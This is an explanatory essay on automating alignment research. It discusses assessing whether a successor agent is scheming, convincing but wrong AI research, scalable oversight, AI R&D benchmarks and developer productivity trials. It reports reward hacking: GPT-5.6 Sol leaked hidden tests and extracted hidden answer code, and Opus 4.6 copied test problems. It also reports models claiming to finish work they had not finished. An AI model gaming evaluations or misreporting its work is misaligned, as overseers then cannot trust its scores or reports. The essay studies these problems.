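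He also reports that when he asked a model directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. People can also read an agent's full record of actions and rerun the agent from the same starting point, which they can't do with a colleague. Bowkis and colleagues' list leaves out these advantages for reviewers, which could outweigh the disadvantages on some kinds of work.

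Greenblatt wrote in April 2026 that the behaviour he described had about a 70% chance of declining greatly within a year on tasks as hard to verify as those he was then giving the models. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. If he is right, reviewers will see steady improvement in work they can judge and may reasonably, but wrongly, assume the same improvement in work they can't.

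### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But they may all assume the persona selection model, a theory that explains a model's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers fails.

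Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the team initially puts the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming at 20%, so the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each paper reports a reassuring result that a non-scheming agent would produce 90% of the time and a scheming agent 45% of the time, which halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the odds to 0.25/2^10 = 0.00024, a probability of about 0.02%.

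Suppose the ten papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, whether or not the agent is scheming. If it is false, a scheming agent produces the reassuring results as often as a non-scheming one, so the papers provide no evidence about scheming. Taking both cases into account, the ten papers multiply the odds by 0.9/2^10 + 0.1 = 0.101. The odds fall only to 0.025, a probability of about 2.5%, which is about a hundred times the first estimate. For n papers and a probability q that the assumption is false, the odds are 0.25 × ((1 − q)/2^n + q).

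| Number of papers | Chance of scheming if papers are independent | Shared assumption, 1% chance it is false | Shared assumption, 10% chance it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 0.27% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 0.25% | 2.4% |

After ten papers, more of the same kind add almost no evidence. An agent that doubled the team's output from 10 papers to 20 would cut the naive estimate a thousandfold but barely change the correct one. Papers that rest on different assumptions would help much more. If five papers rested on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, the probability of scheming would be 0.41%. Faster coding helps here only if the team uses it to run different kinds of experiment, which requires somebody to know which assumptions the existing papers share.

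It is often hard to tell whether papers depend on one another. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique obviously both depend on it, but Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to steer its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most simplifies the calculation, but the assessment then depends on the agent's choice.

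One remedy they suggest is to have an agent periodically run a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. The team would score the new studies on how well a second agent could predict the original studies' conclusions from them alone. People could then check a handful of studies instead of hundreds.

The same arithmetic applies to papers by people, who also share methods and fashions. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI papers to have more in common, because copies of one agent share weights, training data and the biases of the model that scored them in training. That seems likely, but they offer no measurements to support it.

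### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can check most of the alignment research that is needed first. He sorts research by how people evaluate it.

Carlsmith uses the term "number go up" for work judged mainly by whether a clear metric improved. Capabilities research includes a lot of this work, such as training a model to predict text more accurately. Some alignment research also fits, such as trying to lower a model's rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or reward hacking. He considers this kind of work the easiest to evaluate and therefore to automate.

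"Normal science" covers fields such as biology and physics, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record of answering them, thanks to repeated experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. He puts much of alignment research in this category, including a study which found that fine-tuning language models on insecure code made them misaligned more broadly. He also sees some advantages over other sciences. Alignment researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, their experiments run at the speed of computers, and they often need less computing power than capabilities researchers do. He concludes that automating this work should be about as hard as automating biology or physics, and that there is reason for optimism.

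Conceptual research is work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof is available at the time. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and in alignment he includes work on threat models, overall strategies and approaches that nobody can test yet. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks humans have a fairly weak record in conceptual research, since disagreements last so long, and it is the part of alignment he worries about most.

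The honesty project contains all three kinds of work. Lowering the rate of contradictions means improving a metric. Finding out whether the model has merely become vague is normal science, because the team can write new questions and see how the model answers. Deciding what the result implies for a much stronger model is conceptual. Coding gains should help most directly with the first and least with the third.

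Carlsmith doesn't expect people to do all the conceptual work. He thinks a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, will require more of it. But his intermediate goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and he thinks this probably won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. To get there, he suggests automating experimental work and using huge amounts of it to improve the methods for judging everything else, including tests of how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

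Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about where in the work hard judgements arise. He accepts that even the safety case for the intermediate AI is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine the evidence, but he hopes people can manage that. Bowkis and colleagues think hard judgements arise throughout the research, in how an agent sets up each test and in what it counts as a relevant result. Someone who agrees with them will expect much less from a million automated experiments. Neither side has counted such judgements in real projects.

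Carlsmith's picture rests on broad impressions of how well various fields have done, and he calls it highly simplified. He also gives reasons conceptual work might be easier to automate than experimental work. Conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments, and he already finds leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn how to judge work that is hard to check, because they want AI to do biology and devise business strategies. The solutions might carry over to alignment, though he warns that they may arrive too late if companies automate capabilities research first.

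### Research that is convincing but wrong

Others think automated alignment research will usually produce convincing nonsense. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, calls this slop and argues that it is more likely to lead to catastrophe than scheming by an early AI. In his scenario, a company asks a roughly human-level AI how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks fine at first glance, nobody can safely test it, and the alignment team has spent its time on today's models and doesn't know enough to see what is wrong. The company believes the problem is solved and goes ahead.

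Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal doesn't solve the team's problem. Wentworth expects it to produce arguments that sound good to these particular researchers but have subtle loopholes, because such arguments are much easier to find than a solution. This is the optimisation argument again, but it doesn't require training on human feedback. Anyone who searches through many answers and stops at the first convincing one will tend to stop at a wrong one if convincing wrong answers are more common than right ones.

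Abram Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, finds this plausible and describes something similar on a small scale. When he asked models for proofs in his own research, they gave him arguments that looked reasonable but assumed the conclusion partway through. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the flaws in proofs from OpenAI's o1. He concluded that the proofs were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming correct. The models he used were from 2024 and are a poor guide to what current models can prove, but his worry is about the trend.

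A commenter on Demski's post objected that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well. If its alignment ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving AI should fail too, so no superintelligence would be built. The commenter also thought that an unaligned superintelligence is easier to build than an aligned one, partly because trial and error works for the unaligned kind, so people would build it first whether their AI assistants gave them bad answers or no answers.

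Demski replied that the immediate effect of a proposed improvement is quick to test, but its long-term effects are not. A team can discard improvements that obviously fail and keep those that seem to work, and the AI can train on the same short-term signal. The AI might then become very good at making changes that raise next week's scores but remain poor at predicting what those changes will do a year later. Demski preferred dividing the work by short-term and long-term effects to dividing it into capabilities and alignment. That does seem better, because some alignment work, such as lowering a measured rate of sycophancy, gives quick feedback, and some capabilities work gives slow feedback.

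The reply shows that slop and rapid AI progress can go together, but not that they will. That depends on whether AI work with slow feedback becomes convincing faster than it becomes correct. Researchers could measure this by giving reviewers a mix of results from successive models, some known by the organisers to be wrong, and recording how many of the wrong ones the reviewers accept. Wentworth supports the claim with a story and Demski with his own experience, so it remains a hypothesis, though a reasonable one.

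### Whether skill on checkable tasks spreads

If training on checkable tasks makes models good at everything else, people don't need to grade the work that is hard to check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is nearly certain that training will generalize this way. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".

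Amodei thinks reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for success at tasks, is following the same path as the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from a narrow range of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for instance, it would continue the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression. Companies began reinforcement learning with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. They want the model to generalise, as GPT-2 did, so that nobody has to teach it every skill separately.

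Amodei said his one bit of fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Patel objected that this emphasis on verification suggested he did not believe the models generalise. Amodei replied that he was almost sure AI would manage such tasks because generalisation was already visible. If AI does fall short, he said, it will do all the verifiable tasks, and many skills will carry over to other work, but not all. A good deal of alignment research may depend on skills that do not carry over.

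Bowkis and colleagues dispute that models' skill at writing, a fuzzy task, is evidence of generalisation from mathematics and code. People can easily tell good writing from bad, so they can train models on it. They think that training on similar tasks, with feedback from people or from the model's own critiques, better explains the skill. If they are right, success at writing is no reason to expect success where human feedback is unreliable.

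They consider a more deliberate version of the idea, in which a developer trains an agent on a checkable task that closely resembles the one the developer cares about. For example, a developer who wants an agent to design an experiment revealing whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent could learn a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But if the tests are poor, the agent learns to predict the results of poor tests. In the honesty project, it could predict every contradiction without knowing whether a vague reply is dishonest. Nobody could confirm that the skill had carried over without some independent way of judging the experiments the agent designed.

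The remaining evidence is mostly impressions. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly supports Amodei, arguing that trained models often work well on unfamiliar tasks, though less well than on familiar ones. It adds that more work is verifiable than it seems, if one counts the checkable parts of larger tasks. Greenblatt, however, finds that models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check.

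These observations are compatible with partial generalisation, which Amodei also allows for, so the useful question is how much skill carries over to alignment work in particular. Tests on writing or philosophy can't settle this if developers also train models on those subjects with human feedback. A better test would use tasks that had no reliable feedback during training but whose answers became known afterwards. Carlsmith points out that even if enough skill eventually carries over, this may take considerably more powerful models, which are more likely to scheme.

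### Checking research with help

OpenAI's 2022 plan was based on the belief that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. Mathematics is the strongest example of this. Demski has had trouble with flawed proofs, but he still holds that checking a proof is easier than finding one. He says he could always ask a model for a version that a computer can verify, and count it as a failure if the model can't supply one. Some parts of an alignment study are also easier to judge than to come up with. A team may never think of building a second model for comparison, but immediately see the need for one when somebody suggests it.

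Carlsmith also argues that people who think humans could solve alignment by themselves should be less pessimistic about checking, since unaided researchers would have to recognise a solution when they found one. He gives two reasons why this inference is weaker than it looks. First, we usually have good grounds to believe that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, and we rely on this whenever we can't check a result fully, but we may lack those grounds with an AI. Second, alignment experts disagree about which existing research is good, so it isn't clear whose verdict an AI should aim to satisfy.

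When people can't check a judgement directly, they can try to break it into easier ones. Scalable oversight includes methods of this kind, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and the human judge ideally has to settle only the single point that decides the dispute. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods could help but see two obstacles.

Some of the smaller judgements will still be fuzzy. Assessing Agent N+1 might involve deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether Agent N+1 is scheming, and experts could easily disagree about that. Breaking up the task helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question whether this is true of alignment research. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely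 someone divided the task and however many AI debates they heard. He considers work at the level of the best human experts substantially easier to check, and that is the only kind of work he needs to check from the intermediate AI.

The parts must also be recombined. In a debate, the parts normally form a deductive argument, so if each step holds, the conclusion does too. In a safety assessment, each part yields a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another, as they do in the ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't handle these dependencies satisfactorily, though engineers who assess the safety of other systems have proposed mapping them with networks of conditional probabilities.

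These claims can be tested now, unlike many in this debate. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks that a specialist can judge reliably and a non-specialist can't. Non-specialists would judge the AI's work using an oversight method, and a team would compare their verdicts with the specialist's. Another option is to use research projects completed after a model's training data ends, so that the answer exists but the model hasn't seen it. An agent and human participants could each receive the notes and code from the middle of such a project and try to continue it.

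If oversight methods failed on these tasks, we would have little reason to trust them on harder ones. Success would show that non-specialists can use the methods to reach the judgements specialists would, which would make much AI research easier to review. We still wouldn't know whether specialists could use the same methods to judge work beyond their own understanding, because nobody would have a more expert verdict to compare with theirs.

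## What coding and engineering benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks leave out work that is hard to check, so their scores are easy to produce and compare but come almost entirely from tasks with clear success criteria. How well a benchmark indicates an agent's ability to help with alignment research depends on what the agent is given at the start and what it has to decide for itself.

### METR's time horizon

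METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure. METR reasoned that AI agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with individual steps, so the length of a task, defined as the time a human expert needs, should predict whether they succeed. Agents usually work several times faster than the expert on the tasks they complete.

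METR describes the procedure on a page that it updates with new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, which METR scores automatically. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write the curve is

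ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log2(h / t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and b is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. Halving two hours three times gives 15 minutes, so for a 15-minute task the right side is 1.8 and the agent succeeds 86% of the time. On a 16-hour task it succeeds 14% of the time. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 24 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore unreliable on two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

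METR lists several reasons not to read the horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. Its human testers had no background in the tasks, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

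The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut work because they must be scored mechanically, and that records from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real research tasks.

Even for software, the time horizons are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. The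 trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, because the human times would then understate how hard those tasks are.

Doubling a time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolations from the early years of the graph are based partly on progress through this easier range.

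METR's current suite has few long tasks. It has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the previous suite, and 31 of them take people 8 hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

### Three horizons for one model

The uncertainty became much larger in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as trying to raise the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

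| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The same runs thus give horizons that differ by a factor of at least 24, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

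The figures differ because few tasks are long enough to show where Sol starts to fail. If METR counts cheating as success, the success curve falls to 50% at a task length far beyond the longest tasks tested, so the result is an extrapolation. If METR excludes the cheating attempts, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of the interval exceeds five working years.

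METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure suits a team that wants to know how much honest work it would get from Sol, since a model can't copy an answer that doesn't exist yet. But this probably understates what Sol could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. The result also depends on METR catching the cheating, so a model that hid its cheating better would get a longer horizon.

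METR judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This seems reasonable, but because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's result, that result can't also count as evidence for the trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Alignment researchers would have the same difficulty with their own agents, and usually fewer defences against it. METR has hidden tests, automatic searches for cheating and human reviewers who can recognise a proper solution. In the honesty project, an agent that found the script for counting contradictions could train the model to avoid whatever the script detects, and the team would have no correct answer to check the result against.

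### Machine-learning engineering against the clock

METR's suite includes tasks from RE-Bench, an earlier benchmark. Wijk, Lin and colleagues built its seven open-ended environments in machine-learning research engineering and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. They compared people and AI agents by the best result within a total time budget. A 32-hour budget, for example, could cover four eight-hour attempts, of which only the best counts.

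With two hours, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could generate and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, but they gained less from extra time. These models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how current agents would do, but they do show that agents can beat experts at one time limit and lose to them at another. Alignment projects take weeks or months, which is longer than any of these limits.

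### Post-training a model in ten hours

The engineering in the honesty project is a form of post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this work alone. An agent has to improve one of four small untuned models on one of seven tests. It has internet access and ten hours on a single powerful processor, but is given no starting code or training data. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, programming, science, medical advice, creative writing and function calling, which means using software tools with the right arguments.

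In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model that scored 0% on a small sample of programming problems. It found a public dataset, filtered out problems that resembled the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an unrelated loading error, and reached 28.7%. It used the remaining time for a longer run that reached 37.3%. A junior engineer might also have planned a job too long to finish, but the agent recovered from the mistake without help.

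Rank and colleagues weight each test by the inverse of the gap in scores between the untuned models and the versions their developers post-trained. The total therefore measures the average share of the gap that an agent closes, with every test counting equally. The untuned models score 7.5% and the developers' versions 51.1%, so an agent that scores 29.3% has closed half the gap.

Later results come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

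| Agent or model | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned models | 7.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% |
| Untuned models shown worked examples | 18.1% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best in March 2026) | 23.2% | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0% | 72% |
| Developers' own versions | 51.1% | 100% |

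The early gains are the easiest. Untuned models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, and showing them some worked examples closes a quarter of the gap without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching format and instruction-following, and thought getting near 50% would probably take harder methods. The best agents have now passed 30%, so further gains should be better evidence of their skill.

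The average also hides large differences between tests. Sol closes more than the whole gap on function calling, but only about a fifth of it on competition mathematics and a little over a third on creative writing. Beating the developers on one test is less impressive because they were building a general assistant, while the agent had to optimize only for that test.

Cheating also affects these scores. A language model checks each run for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions, and a flagged run gets the untuned model's score. Opus 4.6 led the ranking in March and also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems and renamed the functions. Eight of the flags came from its 12 attempts at the programming test. If each flag marks a separate run, two-thirds of those attempts were penalized, and Opus 4.6's average of 24.7% on that test reflects the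 penalty as much as its engineering.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents cheat more, but their data are mixed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and was never flagged for cheating. They note that the model checking for cheating can miss it or flag agents that didn't cheat.

The agents explored few methods. Nearly all relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and spent their effort adjusting the data and settings. The TrainExplorer system is designed to correct this. One agent plans several strategies from a library of over 300 research papers, and each experiment may change only one component. With the same underlying model, TrainExplorer scored 7.3 points higher than Claude Code and changed strategy 37.5% of the time, versus 9.5%.

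This could mean that scores rise when people supply some of the research judgement the agent lacks, since the rule to change one thing at a time is standard experimental practice. But the library's seven domains match PostTrainBench's seven tests, so part of the gain may come from building the system with this benchmark in mind.

### Published papers with the method removed

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is closer to research because the agent has to invent its own method. Its five tasks are based on prominent machine-learning papers from 2025. Each task keeps the paper's data, scoring scripts and baselines, which are the older methods the paper compared itself with, but removes the paper's new method. The agent's method has to beat the baselines. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, usually the same problem on different datasets.

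An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the best baseline on a task's main sub-task in 1 of 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of all sub-tasks on average. The one success involved a method for explaining which parts of a time series drive a model's prediction. The agent scored 0.589 on one version of the metric, against 0.463 for the published method. On the other version it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573, so the success depends partly on how one combines the two versions.

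On two other tasks, the agent would have done better by submitting the baseline code it already had. Its best attempts reached 94% and 96% of the published score, while the baselines reached about 98%.

To find out whether ideas or engineering held the agent back, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it a short description of the missing method. It still didn't beat the baselines. On a reinforcement-learning task, its plan described the method correctly, but its program never generated the artificial experience the method depends on, and it scored under 2% of the published result. They conclude that execution limited the agent more than ideas did. If so, better engineering should help a great deal, which supports the view that coding gains will carry over.

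The newer agents they tried each had a larger budget of 24 hours and $20. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex completed 62.6% of sub-tasks, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 completed 43.2%. On the published scores, neither beat the baseline on any of the five tasks. Finishing more experiments did not lead to better methods, though with so few runs this may be chance. These models are about a year old, and the best post-training scores have roughly doubled since then, so a new run could give quite different results.

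A lack of new ideas may also have limited the agents. In more than 20 attempts at one task, they produced methods with different names but the same basic approach. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the baselines in the supplied code often led them to it. A person might do the same at first, but a research group would probably notice the repetition after a few attempts.

### What the agent doesn't have to decide

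In all four benchmarks, the agent has to work out how to reach a goal. The benchmarks differ in how much of the project the agent starts with.

| Benchmark | Question | Metric | Data | Starting code | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Given | Given | Given where needed | Varies by task | Time and token limits |
| RE-Bench | Given | Given | Given | Given | Fixed hours |
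| PostTrainBench | Given | Given | Agent finds or makes it | None | Ten hours, or earlier if the agent chooses |
| ResearchGym | Given | Given | Given | Given, with baselines | Time and spending limits |

Every benchmark in the table supplies the question and the metric. A version of the honesty project in the style of PostTrainBench would give the agent the model, the script that counts contradictions, and ten hours to lower the count. The benchmark's designer would already have decided whether that script measures honesty. None of the four benchmarks scores what the agent believes afterwards about a stronger model.

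Researchers also have to decide when to abandon an approach, but a time limit largely makes that decision for the agent. Some newer benchmarks try to test such decisions in a scorable form. *Import AI 461*, an issue of Clark's AI newsletter, describes AARRI-Bench, 82 tasks that Chinese researchers based on their own experience. In one, the agent sees the logs of five failed rounds of tuning, and the correct response is to recommend giving up. Another asks the agent to find missing comparison experiments and decide whether somebody left them out to make the results look better, a skill close to noticing that the honesty project needs a second model. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, scored 68.3%, though the tasks were chosen because human researchers find them straightforward.

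### Do the scores rise together?

If skill transfers widely, a model that improves on one benchmark should improve on the others. Successive models from one developer roughly fit this pattern. Scores rose at each step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on all seven of PostTrainBench's tests, apart from a small dip in science. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on six of the seven.

The pattern is less consistent across developers. The small model trained by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored only 9.7% on function calling, while the one trained by Sol scored 94.4%. But Kimi K3's model beat Sol's on creative writing, medical advice and both kinds of mathematics. One mistake in an agent's training script can account for a large difference in these scores.

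Clark also reports on FrontierCode, in which the software company Cognition grades whether a project's maintainers could accept an agent's code, considering its style and tests as well as whether it works. On the hardest 50 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, GPT-5.5 6.3% and Opus 4.7 5.2%. PostTrainBench also ranks Opus 4.8 first, but puts Opus 4.7 slightly ahead of GPT-5.5.

METR's time horizons match PostTrainBench scores less well. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 under METR's usual scoring. But Sol scored 13 points higher than Opus 4.6 on PostTrainBench. Sol's wide confidence interval or the way METR counts cheating could explain the mismatch.

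Even perfect agreement between benchmarks would be weak evidence of transfer. Nearly every score rises with time, so almost any two benchmarks will look related across models released over several years. Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative, but few of those have scores on the same tests. METR's suite also contains RE-Bench tasks, so a gain on one is partly a gain on the other. And a model may improve at both programming and post-training because its developer trained it on both.

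Combined indices have the same limitation. METR found that an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An index can accelerate like this even if models have not improved at work that its benchmarks leave out.

A better test would track fuzzy tasks alongside crisp ones. METR has started to do this in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.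 When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is a large part of the honesty project, so this result bears more directly on alignment research than any coding score does. But it is only one measurement, and rating designs as either useful or not useful can miss progress, because designs could improve a great deal before one was rated useful. To measure transfer, METR would need its staff to grade designs from several successive models on a finer scale, without knowing which model produced each design, and compare the grades with the models' time horizons.

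## Trials and field studies of people working with AI

A benchmark score shows what an agent can do by itself. How much the agent helps a person also depends on how long that person spends instructing it, waiting for it and checking its work, and on what other work the result needs before anyone can use it. Most studies of this cover software developers. Their estimates range from a slowdown to a doubling of output, and the gains are smaller for software released than for code written.

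### METR's trial of experienced developers

Early company trials found modest gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three experiments covering 4,867 developers, some of whom were randomly given an assistant that suggests code as they type. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Task counts are also an imperfect measure, because a developer can complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

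Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this by defining the tasks before AI could affect them. For this METR trial, they recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, and AI was allowed on 136 of the 246 tasks. Developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they could ignore the AI if they expected it not to help. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

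Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which is a speedup of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, a speedup of 1.25. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Researchers who estimate their own speedup, like the safety researcher who put it at 3 to 5, rely on the same kind of impression.

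In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and background knowledge that nobody had written down. The sample was too small to settle how much each mattered.

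Random assignment makes it hard to blame the slowdown on harder tasks, and the result held up under several other analyses of the data. But it applies to a narrow setting, in which the developers knew their code extremely well, the tasks were meant to take at most two hours, and the models are now far out of date. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between how much developers believed AI sped them up and its measured effect is probably the more lasting finding, though nobody knows whether it is as wide with current agents.

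### Why METR changed the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February but warned that they are an unreliable guide to how AI currently affects developers.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
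| Late 2025: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero effect. The bigger problem was that developers no longer wanted to risk having to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for this reason. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

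Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and two take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial finds no effect. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but a minority of tasks can account for nearly all the gain. Because of this selection, METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

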